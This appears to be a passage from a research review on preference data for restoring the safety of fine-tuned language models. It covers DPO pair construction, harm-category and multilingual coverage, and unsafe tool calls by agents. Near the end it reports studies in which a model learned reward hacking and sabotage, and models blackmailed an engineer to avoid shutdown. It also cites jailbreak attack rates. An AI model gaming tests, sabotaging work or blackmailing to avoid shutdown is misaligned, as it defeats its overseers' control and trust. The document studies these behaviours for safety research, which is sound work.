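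Filtering the data to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores made training raise refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also raised them, but with larger shares the rates fell again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did.

The pairs with low scores mostly had one refusal and one compliant answer. A developer with reliable safety labels could therefore remove most of the harmful pairs by keeping only those with one safe and one unsafe response, as Kumar and colleagues did for PiKacHHU. This would not require computing hidden states. The experiment did not compare the two filters, so it is unclear whether the score adds anything beyond the labels.

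#### Later evidence on displacement

Making the chosen responses less likely does not always make a model less safe. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained base models from eight families on Alpaca and then on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. On Gemma-2, both DPO and SafeDPO made the chosen responses markedly less likely. Yet across the models, these two methods were among the best at resisting harmful requests, though they also led to more refusals of harmless requests and poorer answers. The lost probability may have gone to other refusals, which would be benign by Razin and colleagues' definition. PKU-SafeRLHF also differs from the SORRY-Bench pairs because small models without safety training wrote its answers, so few of its pairs should contain two refusals.

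Cherednichenko and Klypa propose a loss that ties each response to its original probability. Alongside a term for the preference, it contains the penalty

$$\mathcal L_R=\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\!\left(\tfrac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

The penalty is zero when both responses are as likely as they were under the reference model, and grows if either becomes more or less likely. With the penalty, the chosen responses stayed closer to their original likelihood, and the models were nearly as safe as those trained with DPO, with fewer needless refusals.

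Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that filtering out near-identical pairs discards useful comparisons. Their method makes small random changes to the weights and checks whether each change raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It then combines the results into a direction for updating the weights, which lets near-identical pairs contribute without the DPO loss. They accept the earlier safety result and test their method on general chat benchmarks, so they do not replicate the fall in refusals.

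### Responses from different writers

Making the two responses more distinct is not enough either. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of building pairs on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model first had supervised training on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, then DPO training on 10,000 pairs, with the same PKU-SafeRLHF prompts for every method. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark that the model answered with a response GPT-4o scored 5 on a harm scale of 1 to 5.

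| Chosen and rejected responses | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's chosen answer over the model's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 56.5 |
| A larger model's answer over the model's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 53.8 |
| Best and worst answers from six small models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28.3 |
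| Original pairs with human labels | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 25.7 |
| Best and worst answers from 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14.3 |

"Best" and "worst" here mean the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Pairs in which the model being trained wrote both responses gave the lowest rate on all six models. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF. The choice of recipe hardly affected general ability. When they applied the recipes to UltraFeedback prompts, average scores on five standard benchmarks differed by no more than about two points for any model, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would miss the problem.

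The largest gap in the table is between the top three rows and the other four. In the top three, the source of an answer determined its label, and the model's own answer was always the rejected one. In the other four, a person or a reward model compared the answers to each prompt. On every model, each of the top three recipes did worse than each of the other four.

#### Loss curves and linear separability

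Wang and colleagues blame superficial differences between the chosen and rejected responses. When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, the training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps. When both responses were the model's own, the loss stayed fairly high and fell slowly. A fast drop matters because a pair's weight in the DPO gradient equals $1-e^{-\mathcal L}$, where $\mathcal L$ is its loss. A pair whose loss has reached 0.05 has a weight of about 0.05, down from 0.5 at the start of training. Once a model has learned any feature that distinguishes the two responses in nearly every pair, it learns little more from the data.

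To test how easy such a feature was to find, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, with scores close to 1 and 0, but the scores overlapped when one model had written both responses. Across all the models and recipes, attacks succeeded least often when separability, measured by the classifier's loss, was moderate. They succeeded more often when the responses were very easy to tell apart and, to a lesser degree, when they were very hard to tell apart, perhaps because those responses hardly differed in safety.

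This plot can't show that separability caused the harm, because the recipes also differed in who wrote the answers and how the answers were labeled. The researchers tried to identify the cue using pairs with the dataset's chosen answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The starting attack success rate was 51%. Matching the average length of the two sides changed it to 49%, removing formatting marks to 60%, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores to 53%. With 100 test prompts, each rate has a sampling error of about five points, so none of these changes clearly helped. Neither length, formatting nor relevance explains the result alone, so the idea that the models learned style instead of safety remains a hypothesis.

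#### Labels that nobody checked

Unchecked labels are another possible explanation. All three fixed recipes used the response of the model being trained as the rejected one, even when that response was already a refusal. Many of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF are also unsafe. GPT-4o's answers are less likely to be harmful, but pairing its refusal with the trained model's own refusal would create the kind of pair that caused displacement on SORRY-Bench.

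An experiment on general chat data shows how much this kind of labelling can matter. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, collected one answer to each prompt from Gemma-2-9B and one from the weaker Mistral-7B. A reward model scored the Gemma answer higher about 70% of the time, so always choosing the Gemma answer reversed roughly 30% of the labels but left the responses unchanged. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on each version and measured its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions. The untrained model's win rate was 14.2%. Training with the reward model's labels raised it to 20.0%, while training with the Gemma answer always chosen lowered it to 10.3%. For Llama-2-7B the gap was much smaller, with win rates of 14.1% and 13.3% respectively.

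Even this comparison does not separate the two explanations. Always labeling the stronger model's response as chosen adds errors, but it also makes every trait of that model a perfect predictor of the chosen response. Gemma used more emojis, for example, and the trained model's answers reflected such differences in style. To isolate the effect of style, a study would need pairs from two sources with correct safety labels, where each source supplies the chosen response half of the time.

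### Do the two findings conflict?

The studies appear to contradict each other. Razin and colleagues made models less safe by training them on their own responses, the method that worked best in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Razin and colleagues also trained models on "gold" responses to SORRY-Bench, which came from a varied group of base and safety-trained models. The gold pairs caused no displacement and no loss of refusals, even though Wang and colleagues warn against mixing sources.

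Much of the disagreement comes from how each study selected responses. Razin and colleagues took two responses from a model that mostly refused, so the responses in most pairs did not differ in safety. Wang and colleagues took several responses and kept the two extremes. If a model refuses a given request 80% of the time and its responses are independent, two samples have only a 32% chance of containing one refusal and one compliant answer. Eight samples have an 83% chance of containing at least one of each. Wang and colleagues' models had also received weaker safety training, which probably made their answers more varied.

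The gold pairs resemble only some of the multi-model recipes. Human raters labelled each gold response, so the preferred response did not depend on which model wrote it. The closest matches in the table are the pairs chosen from 11 models and the original human-labelled pairs, with average attack success of 22.2% and 25.7%, far below the 54–57% of the fixed recipes. However, the safety-trained models may have written most of the gold refusals, in which case style would partly predict the label in the gold pairs too.

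The studies also differ in what they measured. Razin and colleagues counted refusals, while Wang and colleagues' main score counts only the most harmful answers. Wang and colleagues also report a keyword score, the share of answers that contain no standard refusal phrase. Models trained on pairs from 11 models averaged 36% on this score, compared with 54% for models trained on their own pairs, and the 11-model pairs gave a score as low or lower for all six models tested. After training on its own answers, Mistral v0.3 left out refusal phrases 68% of the time but gave the most harmful kind of answer only 3% of the time, so it apparently avoided harm without using the standard phrases.

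A model's own answers beat a well-labelled mixture on the measure the test used, but the mixture would have won if the test had counted refusals. The fixed recipes, which let the source decide the label, did poorly on average by both measures, so the evidence against them is stronger than the evidence against using several sources.

### A difference in safety and in little else

Both sets of results fit the rule that the two responses should differ clearly in safety and as little as possible otherwise. Two refusals don't differ enough in safety, while a polished GPT-4o answer and a rough one from a small model differ in too many other ways.

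Huang and Goyal turned this idea into a score for general preference data. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1},$$

where $r_\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' scores from a reward model, $e_\Delta$ is their edit distance, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the starting model. The numerator stands for the difference that the model should learn, and the denominator for all the differences together.

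Datasets with a higher average score tended to improve models more, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlations for the score's separate parts were weaker, at 0.43 for the reward difference, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability. When the researchers used the score to select pairs from Llama-2's own responses, both the reward difference and the similarity of the responses mattered. Selecting by the full score gave a win rate of 22.4%. Selecting only for similarity, without the reward difference, gave 14.8%, not much above the untrained model's 12.6%. Dropping edit distance from the full score raised the win rate to 24.0% on this test but lowered the scores on two others.

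They also had GPT-4o-mini list the main differences between the responses in 200 training pairs, and between a model's answers before and after training. Relevant differences, such as truthfulness, and irrelevant ones, such as tone, were distributed similarly in the two lists. This is the most direct evidence here that a model learns the differences its pairs contain, in roughly the proportions they occur. But it comes from general chat data, where the goal was helpfulness.

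#### Tests on safety data

A test with robots in simulated homes comes closer to the rule. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that plans household tasks from images and instructions. In one task, it must put a peach on a dirty plate, and the safe course is to wipe the plate first. When the agent broke a safety rule, the researchers returned the simulation to the step that caused the violation. They gave the agent feedback from a critic model, let it choose a safer action, and then deleted the feedback. The resulting pair shared the same history and differed only in the next action.

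The untrained agent finished 3.1% of the tasks safely. Training on these matched pairs raised this to 28.1%, while DPO on whole safe and unsafe runs, which differed at many steps, lowered it to zero. Restricting the whole runs to those that completed the task did not help. However, the matched-pair training included a supervised warm-up, and supervised training alone reached 21.9%. These rates are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test had 32 tasks, with nine finished safely after matched-pair training and seven after supervised training alone. The results clearly count against using pairs of whole runs, but they are only weak evidence that matched pairs work better than supervised training on good examples.

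*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared original PKU-SafeRLHF text pairs with a set filtered for contrast. DPO on the filtered pairs made Qwen2.5-1.5B more resistant to a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, and results on Llama-3.1-8B also depended on how the pairs were built. More pairs helped with either kind of data. These results support the first half of the rule, that the two responses should differ clearly in safety. However, a filter for contrast would probably also remove pairs in which both responses are unsafe, so part of the gain may come from having more safe examples among the chosen responses.

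Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, looked at a less visible mismatch. A safe answer is often brief and cautious, while an unsafe one can be long and detailed, and a model may find one of them much easier to predict from the prompt. They measured this with mutual information, estimated as

$$I(x,y)=H(y)-H(y\mid x),$$

where $H(y)$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt and $H(y\mid x)$ is its uncertainty with the prompt. They then split 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs into halves with small and large gaps between the two responses and trained models on each.

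The half with large gaps produced higher reward margins in training but less safe models. Mistral-7B scored 1.28% better on the StrongREJECT benchmark and 4% better on XSTest when trained on the half with small gaps, and Qwen2-7B showed a similar pattern. These differences are small, but they agree with the loss curves of Wang and colleagues, since in both studies the data that was easier to fit produced the less safe model. A developer should therefore not choose between datasets by how quickly the loss falls or how large the margin becomes.

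*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen responses mainly determines DPO's results, and that a stronger contrast with the rejected responses helps largely because it comes with better chosen ones. On that view, developers should focus on writing good chosen responses and worry less about the rejected ones. The safety results fit this only in part. A dataset full of unsafe chosen responses would be poor whether quality or contrast matters more. But GPT-4o probably wrote better answers than any of the six small models, and using its answers as the chosen responses gave some of the worst safety results.

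### Building pairs for a damaged model

None of these experiments involved repairing a model that later fine-tuning had damaged. An obvious way to build data for such a repair is to pair a refusal from the original aligned model with a harmful answer from the damaged one. This has the same weakness as the three fixed recipes, because the source of a response always reveals its label. The two models share most of their weights, so their styles may be closer than those of GPT-4o and a small model. But fine-tuning changes style as well as safety, so DPO could lower its loss by pushing the model away from the style it learned for its new task. Nobody has yet measured how serious this problem is.

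The alternative is to get both responses from the damaged model. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the video company Bilibili used a version of this for an ordinary chat model. For unsafe requests, the developers compared using human-written refusals as the chosen responses with using refusals the model wrote itself after a system prompt told it to refuse. With the human refusals, the rejected response was the model's ordinary answer. The human refusals had very low probability under the model, and training towards them made it refuse too much and forget other skills. The developers kept the model's own refusals, which avoided both problems. The report gives no figures for this comparison, so it is evidence of the developers' experience rather than a measured effect.

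A damaged model can often still write a refusal, as Guo and colleagues found when they started its answers with "I'm sorry". Repeated sampling may also produce one. If a model complies with a request 75% of the time, ten independent samples have about a 94% chance of including at least one refusal. Two samples have only a 37.5% chance of including one refusal and one compliant answer.

But the average hides large differences between prompts. A model that complies with 75% of requests may refuse some nearly always and others almost never. Sampling then produces no refusals for the requests where the model is least safe, so a filter that requires a clear contrast would drop them from the training set. Li and colleagues' method of prompting the model to refuse could recover some of these cases. Otherwise, the remaining pairs would be well matched but would leave out the requests where the model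 most needs correction.

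## Which harms, languages and settings the prompts cover

When a user asks about a harm the preference pairs don't cover, writes in a language they don't include, or gives the model tools, the model behaves safely only if what it learned from the pairs carries over. In experiments, much of it carries over between harm topics, but it carries over less reliably from English to other languages and often doesn't carry over from chat to tool use.

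### How training reaches other prompts

The DPO loss is an average over the pairs in the dataset, so a prompt outside the dataset has no term of its own. Training affects the answer to such a prompt only because all prompts share the same weights. Let $m(x)$ be the gap between the implicit rewards of the safer and the less safe response to prompt $x$. One small gradient step on a correctly labelled pair with prompt $x$ changes the gap on another prompt $x'$ by approximately

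$$\Delta m(x')\approx\eta\,\sigma\big(-m(x)\big)\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta m(x'),\,\nabla_\theta m(x)\big\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The inner product measures whether the same changes to the weights would widen both gaps. If it is large and positive, a pair about a forged doctor's note also makes the model safer on a request for a forged prescription. If it is near zero, the second request gains nothing, and if it is negative, the model becomes less safe there. When $x'$ and $x$ are the same prompt, the inner product is a squared length and cannot be negative. Training therefore constrains behaviour most reliably on the prompts it contains.

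The factor $\sigma(-m(x))$ shrinks as the model learns the training pairs, so further steps eventually stop improving its responses to other prompts too. Training on a narrow dataset can therefore stop making the model safer while it still answers harmful requests that the dataset doesn't cover.

Safe behaviour carries over to an unfamiliar request only if the model recognises the request as harmful and connects that recognition to a suitable response. A change of language can make the harm harder to recognise. When the model has tools, it may also struggle to respond suitably, because declining may mean not calling a function instead of writing an apology.

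### What an average hides

Suppose a realigned model answers 5% of harmful requests in each of nine harm categories and 60% in a tenth. If every category has the same number of test requests, the overall attack success rate is $(9\times5+60)/10=10.5\%$, the same as for a model that answers 10.5% in every category. If the tenth category makes up only 2% of the test requests, the overall rate drops to 6.1%. If the test leaves out that category, the rate is 5%.

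An average across languages can hide a much higher attack success rate in one of them. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a Qwen-3-8B model trained with DPO had an average attack success rate of 19.53% across the ten languages of MultiJail, a set of harmful requests. The rate was 94.92% in Swahili and averaged about 11% in the other nine languages. A Llama-3-8B model had a lower average of 8.44%, but its rate in Swahili was 53.33%.

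Test sets also weight harms unequally. Of the 1,900 requests in the set that Zhang and colleagues used to measure realignment, 484 concern hate speech and only 56 concern financial advice.

### Two datasets with different harm categories

The main evidence on harm categories from realignment itself is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of two public datasets. They took 50 pairs from each of 10 categories in hh-rlhf (500 pairs) and 50 from each of 19 categories in safe-rlhf (950 pairs). They used each set to try to repair six damaged copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and six of Gemma-2-9B-it.

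The repairs were repeated with DPO and five other training methods. Four of these, LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3, are forms of supervised fine-tuning that train only a small number of added weights. The fifth, ORPO, adds a preference term to the supervised loss.

The unsafety score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the 1,900 requests for which at least two of three judge models rated the answer unsafe. The table shows the average change in that score after realignment, so negative numbers mean a safer model. The Gemma averages cover the five copies that had kept most of their safety and exclude the sixth, which had lost it.

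| Method | Llama, safe-rlhf | Llama, hh-rlhf | Gemma, safe-rlhf | Gemma, hh-rlhf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −0.22 | −0.10 | +0.18 | +0.08 |
| QLoRA | −0.20 | −0.06 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| AdaLoRA | −0.21 | −0.07 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| IA3 | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| DPO | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| ORPO | −0.25 | +0.06 | +0.33 | +0.22 |

On Llama, safe-rlhf gave the better average repair with every method, but results varied widely between copies. DPO on safe-rlhf lowered the score of two copies by 0.76 and left two others almost unchanged.

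The five Gemma copies had little unsafe behavior to correct, and several methods made them less safe. In the worst case, ORPO on safe-rlhf raised the score by 0.40, from about 0.02 to 0.42. LoRA, QLoRA, DPO and ORPO each improved the sixth copy by 0.31 to 0.39 on the same data.

In the Gemma results, safe-rlhf did more damage than hh-rlhf despite covering more categories, so wider coverage cannot explain the difference. The models may have imitated unsafe "chosen" answers. The safe-rlhf pairs come from the PKU-SafeRLHF project, and the judge used by Kumar and colleagues rated most of that project's chosen responses unsafe. The three methods that did the most damage all train the model to imitate the chosen responses, while DPO, which does not, left these copies about as safe as before. But AdaLoRA and IA3 also train by imitation and did little harm, perhaps because they changed the model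 less. Another possible explanation is supervised fine-tuning itself, which can weaken safeguards even when the training answers are harmless. Zhang and colleagues did not test either explanation, which would require repeating the runs with only the safe chosen responses.

#### Which categories improved

The results by category varied more with the dataset than with the method or the base model. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern by comparing plots of the ten test categories, without a statistical test. It fits a coverage effect better than the overall scores do, because it would be expected if models became safer mainly where they had training pairs. It could equally arise if a dataset's labels were more accurate for some harms than for others.

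The hh-rlhf sample has a category for specialised advice, while safe-rlhf has none for legal, financial or medical advice. The test set contains 255 requests for such advice. If coverage matters most, models realigned with hh-rlhf should do relatively well on these requests, despite their weaker overall result.

Factors other than size and the number of categories also affect how well a dataset repairs a model. In a further experiment on Llama with ORPO, the best repair came from a third set with only 390 pairs in 13 categories, in which every chosen response declined the request, while the first round of repair with hh-rlhf lowered the unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63. The small set had cleaner chosen responses, but it also had the advantage of containing the same questions that were involved in the damage. Someone repairing a model from an unknown source would rarely have such a close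 match.

An experiment to isolate the effect of coverage would draw all its preference pairs from one source with checked labels. It would compare, for example, 500 pairs from five harm categories with 500 from nineteen, and report results for each test category separately.

### Topics and prompt styles kept out of training

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety training transfers to topics left out of the training data. They collected 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets and rewrote them in about 20 styles meant to get past a model's safeguards. The training prompts covered six broad topics, including violent crime, cybercrime and self-harm. The test prompts covered three others: illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes such as fraud, and health. The test also used prompt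 styles absent from the training data.

After DPO training, the attack success rate of four Llama and Qwen chat models fell by 10 to 30% on topics and styles not seen in training, so the models had learned something more general than how to respond to the six training topics. Most of the reduction came from the first 2,000 preference pairs, and only the smallest Qwen model kept improving steadily as the data grew.

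The study also contains the clearest evidence against the importance of variety. The researchers varied the number of training topics from one to six and the number of prompt styles from one to twelve. More variety helped in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of pairs mattered more. Size may also explain the result of the comparison between hh-rlhf and safe-rlhf, where the better set was nearly twice as large.

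All four models were official chat versions that had already received safety training, probably on the test topics too. The new pairs may have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse instead of teaching the models to recognise new harms. A model damaged by fine-tuning may also retain a tendency that new pairs can strengthen, since Guo and colleagues found that the refusal signal can survive the damage. That would help explain how a single example can restore refusals in some experiments described in a later section. Transfer should be harder if the damage has removed the model's ability to recognise a harm, or if the original training never covered it.

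The topics in this test were also fairly similar. Fraud is a new topic for a model trained on cybercrime, but both involve deception for gain, and both appeared as direct requests for text in English. Varying the topic within that range may add little because the prompts already share most of the relevant features. The result does not extend to prompts in other languages or to settings where the model can do more than write text.

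Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues built pairs in which the rejected response was always an unsafe answer from the trained model itself and the chosen one came from a Mistral or Phi model. Their models became safer. Wang and colleagues got poor results from similar recipes, but they did not check whether the model's own answer was unsafe. This fits the view that unchecked labels caused part of those poor results, although Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did not compare other recipes.

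### Do English pairs protect other languages?

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran an experiment that closely resembles realignment. They started with two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, after other developers had removed the models' ability to refuse. They then trained both with DPO on RefusEU, their own set of preference pairs in 12 European languages, with 2,889 training pairs per language.

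In every pair, the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer. The researchers manually checked 1,200 pairs across the languages, and the chosen response was a valid refusal in all of them. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain differences between the trained models.

The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The high-resource languages, for which a lot of training text exists, are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The paper classes Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource.

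| Training pairs | Number of pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
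| Original chat model | – | 2.02 | 18.49 | 1.61 | 4.42 |

English preference pairs alone removed most of the larger model's harmful answers in every language, but left wide gaps between languages. The rate of harmful answers was 0.05% in English, 13.54% in Slovak and 19.80% in Slovenian. With pairs in all 12 languages, the Slovenian rate was 1.47%.

The English set was also much smaller, so the amount of data could explain part of this difference. But on the 70-billion-parameter model, covering a language seems to have helped beyond the effect of adding more pairs. Going from English alone to six high-resource languages gave six times as much data and cut the average for low-resource languages from 9.06% to 5.18%. Adding the six low-resource languages only doubled the data, but cut the average to 0.77%.

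The smaller model's results do not fit this account. For low-resource languages, training on English pairs alone gave a lower rate than training on all 12 languages, 3.29% against 5.98%. The paper describes the full set as the safest overall for both models, but in its own figures the set without English did better for the smaller model, averaging 2.13% against 3.52% for the full set.

A change in the language of the answers may account for some of this. After English-only training, the smaller model's share of answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. It may have learned to refuse by switching to another language, and attack success rates count such answers as fully safe. The larger model nearly always answered in the language of the question, so its results are better evidence about whether refusal itself carried over from English.

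#### The language a model knows best

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, with the same number of pairs for each, so the amount of data cannot explain the differences in the results. After training on English, the model had an average attack success rate of 2.5% across all 12 languages. After training on Latvian, the average was 20.8%, and the model still gave harmful answers to 35% of the English requests.

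English pairs often worked better than pairs in the test language. On Latvian requests, the rate was 6.16% after training on English and 8.07% after training on Latvian. English pairs also worked better for Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian, while German, French, Czech and Slovenian gained more from their own pairs. These results do not fit a simple rule that each language needs its own pairs, although the tendency to switch languages complicates the comparison.

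English may have this advantage because the model knows it best. *MPO* (2025), which describes a method for passing safety preferences from one language to others, found that Chinese was a better source than English for Qwen2.5, a model trained heavily on both. Related languages also had similar results in the RefusEU experiments. For example, Spanish and Portuguese tended to have similar rates in models trained on other languages.

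Safety data from high-resource languages is not always enough, and how well it works depends heavily on the base model. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) describes a method that trains only the neurons that several languages appear to share for safety. When trained this way on data from high-resource languages alone, Gemma-2-9B still had an average attack success rate of 42.88% across the test languages on AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful requests. Two other models had rates of 12.20% and 7.22% on the same test.

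#### From many languages to unseen ones

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) asked whether training in many languages also protects languages that the data leaves out. Their dataset, MSafeTemp, starts from harmful requests in English. A language model replaces the words that make a request harmful with labelled blanks, translates the remaining sentence, and fills the blanks in the new language. This avoids the refusals that safety-trained models often give when asked to translate a harmful request.

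Chat models were trained on prompts in 44 languages, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. They were then tested on different requests in those languages and 16 others. The table shows attack success rates before and after training, excluding English.

| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 unseen languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
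| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

The rate of unsafe responses fell nearly as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it included, or ended at a similar level. But there were exceptions in both groups. Apertus's rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, neither of which was in the training data. Having prompts in a language also does not guarantee that the model learns from them, since Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% even though the training data included Amharic.

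The researchers did not train a comparison model on the same amount of English data, so the experiment shows that broad training transfers widely but not that its breadth was necessary. Another of their tests suggests that fewer languages can be enough. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on RefusEU gave no unsafe answers to MultiJail requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which RefusEU does not include. The original chat model gave unsafe answers to 4.3% of them. But a model that refused every request would get the same score as the trained model, so this result needs a matching test with harmless prompts, which the next section covers.

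Translation also leaves out local knowledge. A translated English request about an extremist group still names the same group, but a user elsewhere may ask about a local one. Neuwinger and colleagues made versions of the prompts that named real groups, events and institutions from each language's region. The local versions did not generally produce harmful answers more often. But when the researchers kept the wording fixed, fewer than half of the successful requests worked in both the local and general versions. A test with only translated prompts would therefore miss some failures.

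An English test also can't show whether a model gives harmful answers more often in English or in translation. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no harmful answers to the original English requests but averaged 13.7% harmful answers after translation. Llama-3.3-70B's rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% after translation. The direction of the gap can also depend on the judge, since one alternative judge reversed it on a smaller sample of answers from Apertus-8B.

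### From chat to tools

A language model becomes an agent when developers let it act through tools, such as functions that send an email or change a record. Suppose a clinic's assistant can issue sick notes through a tool. It may refuse to write a forged note in chat but still call the tool with an invented diagnosis. That call would cause the harm even if the assistant also wrote a refusal.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets with and without tools. A fixed rule for each of 20 tools identified unsafe calls, for example one that bypassed a required approval. Their main measure counts only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, and asks what share led to an unsafe call when tools were available:

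$$\Delta=\frac{\text{refused in chat and unsafe with tools}}{\text{refused in chat}}.$$

The measure counts only refused requests so that a model that rarely refuses does not appear to have a large transfer problem. The last two columns of the table show the same measure with neutral instructions and with instructions that included a safety reminder.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | With neutral instructions | With a safety reminder |
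|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 8% | 4% |

The models that refused most often in chat were not the safest with tools. Qwen and Llama had almost the same refusal rate, but Qwen made unsafe calls more than twice as often on the requests it had refused. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls is less reassuring because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

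Gupta and colleagues also measured an internal signal associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool rather than leading it to a safer call. Both kinds of carry-over seem to fail here, because the model's internal response to the harm is weaker and its refusal signal only partly controls what it does.

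Other studies found the same gap in other models. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six frontier models in six regulated fields and found cases in which a model refused in text but still made a forbidden tool call, including 219 in which the instructions stressed safety. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that access to tools led models that followed the rules in text to break them.

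These studies tested finished models, so they cannot show that a lack of tool use in the training data caused the gap. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the prompts with tools also named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. Testing whether coverage caused the gap requires experiments that change the safety training.

#### What chat-style safety training repaired

In Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks where it could cheat by passing the tests without solving the problem. When it learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other ways, including sabotage. After RLHF with ordinary chat-style prompts, the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still behaved badly in agentic tasks. More varied safety training was among the remedies that worked.

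This case resembles realignment because safety training followed damage from training for another purpose. Unlike the repairs described earlier, it used RLHF instead of DPO on a fixed set of pairs. The harm also differed, because the model acted against the people it was working for as well as complying with harmful users. The case still shows how a test that resembles the repair data can fail to reveal what the repair missed.

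Anthropic similarly thinks that its reliance on chat data was largely responsible for failures in its Claude 4 models. In earlier experiments that put Claude and other companies' models into fictional dilemmas, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models used chat-based RLHF data without tool use. Such data had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat.

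To check the explanation, the company ran a reduced version of its safety training on a smaller model. The rate of bad behaviour in agentic tests fell only slightly and levelled off early, so more data of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, by contrast, found that volume mattered more than variety, but their training and test prompts all came from the same setting. Extra preference pairs seem to help most when the test prompts differ from the training prompts only in topic or wording.

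#### Broader safety training

One response is to add agentic tasks to the training data. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several methods that do this. AgentAlign combines refusals of harmful tasks with harmless multi-step tasks. Another method trains an agent to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. Most of this work involves tools with named functions and explicit inputs. The effect of each action is much less clear when an agent operates a computer by clicking and typing, so coverage of one type of agent may not extend to the other.

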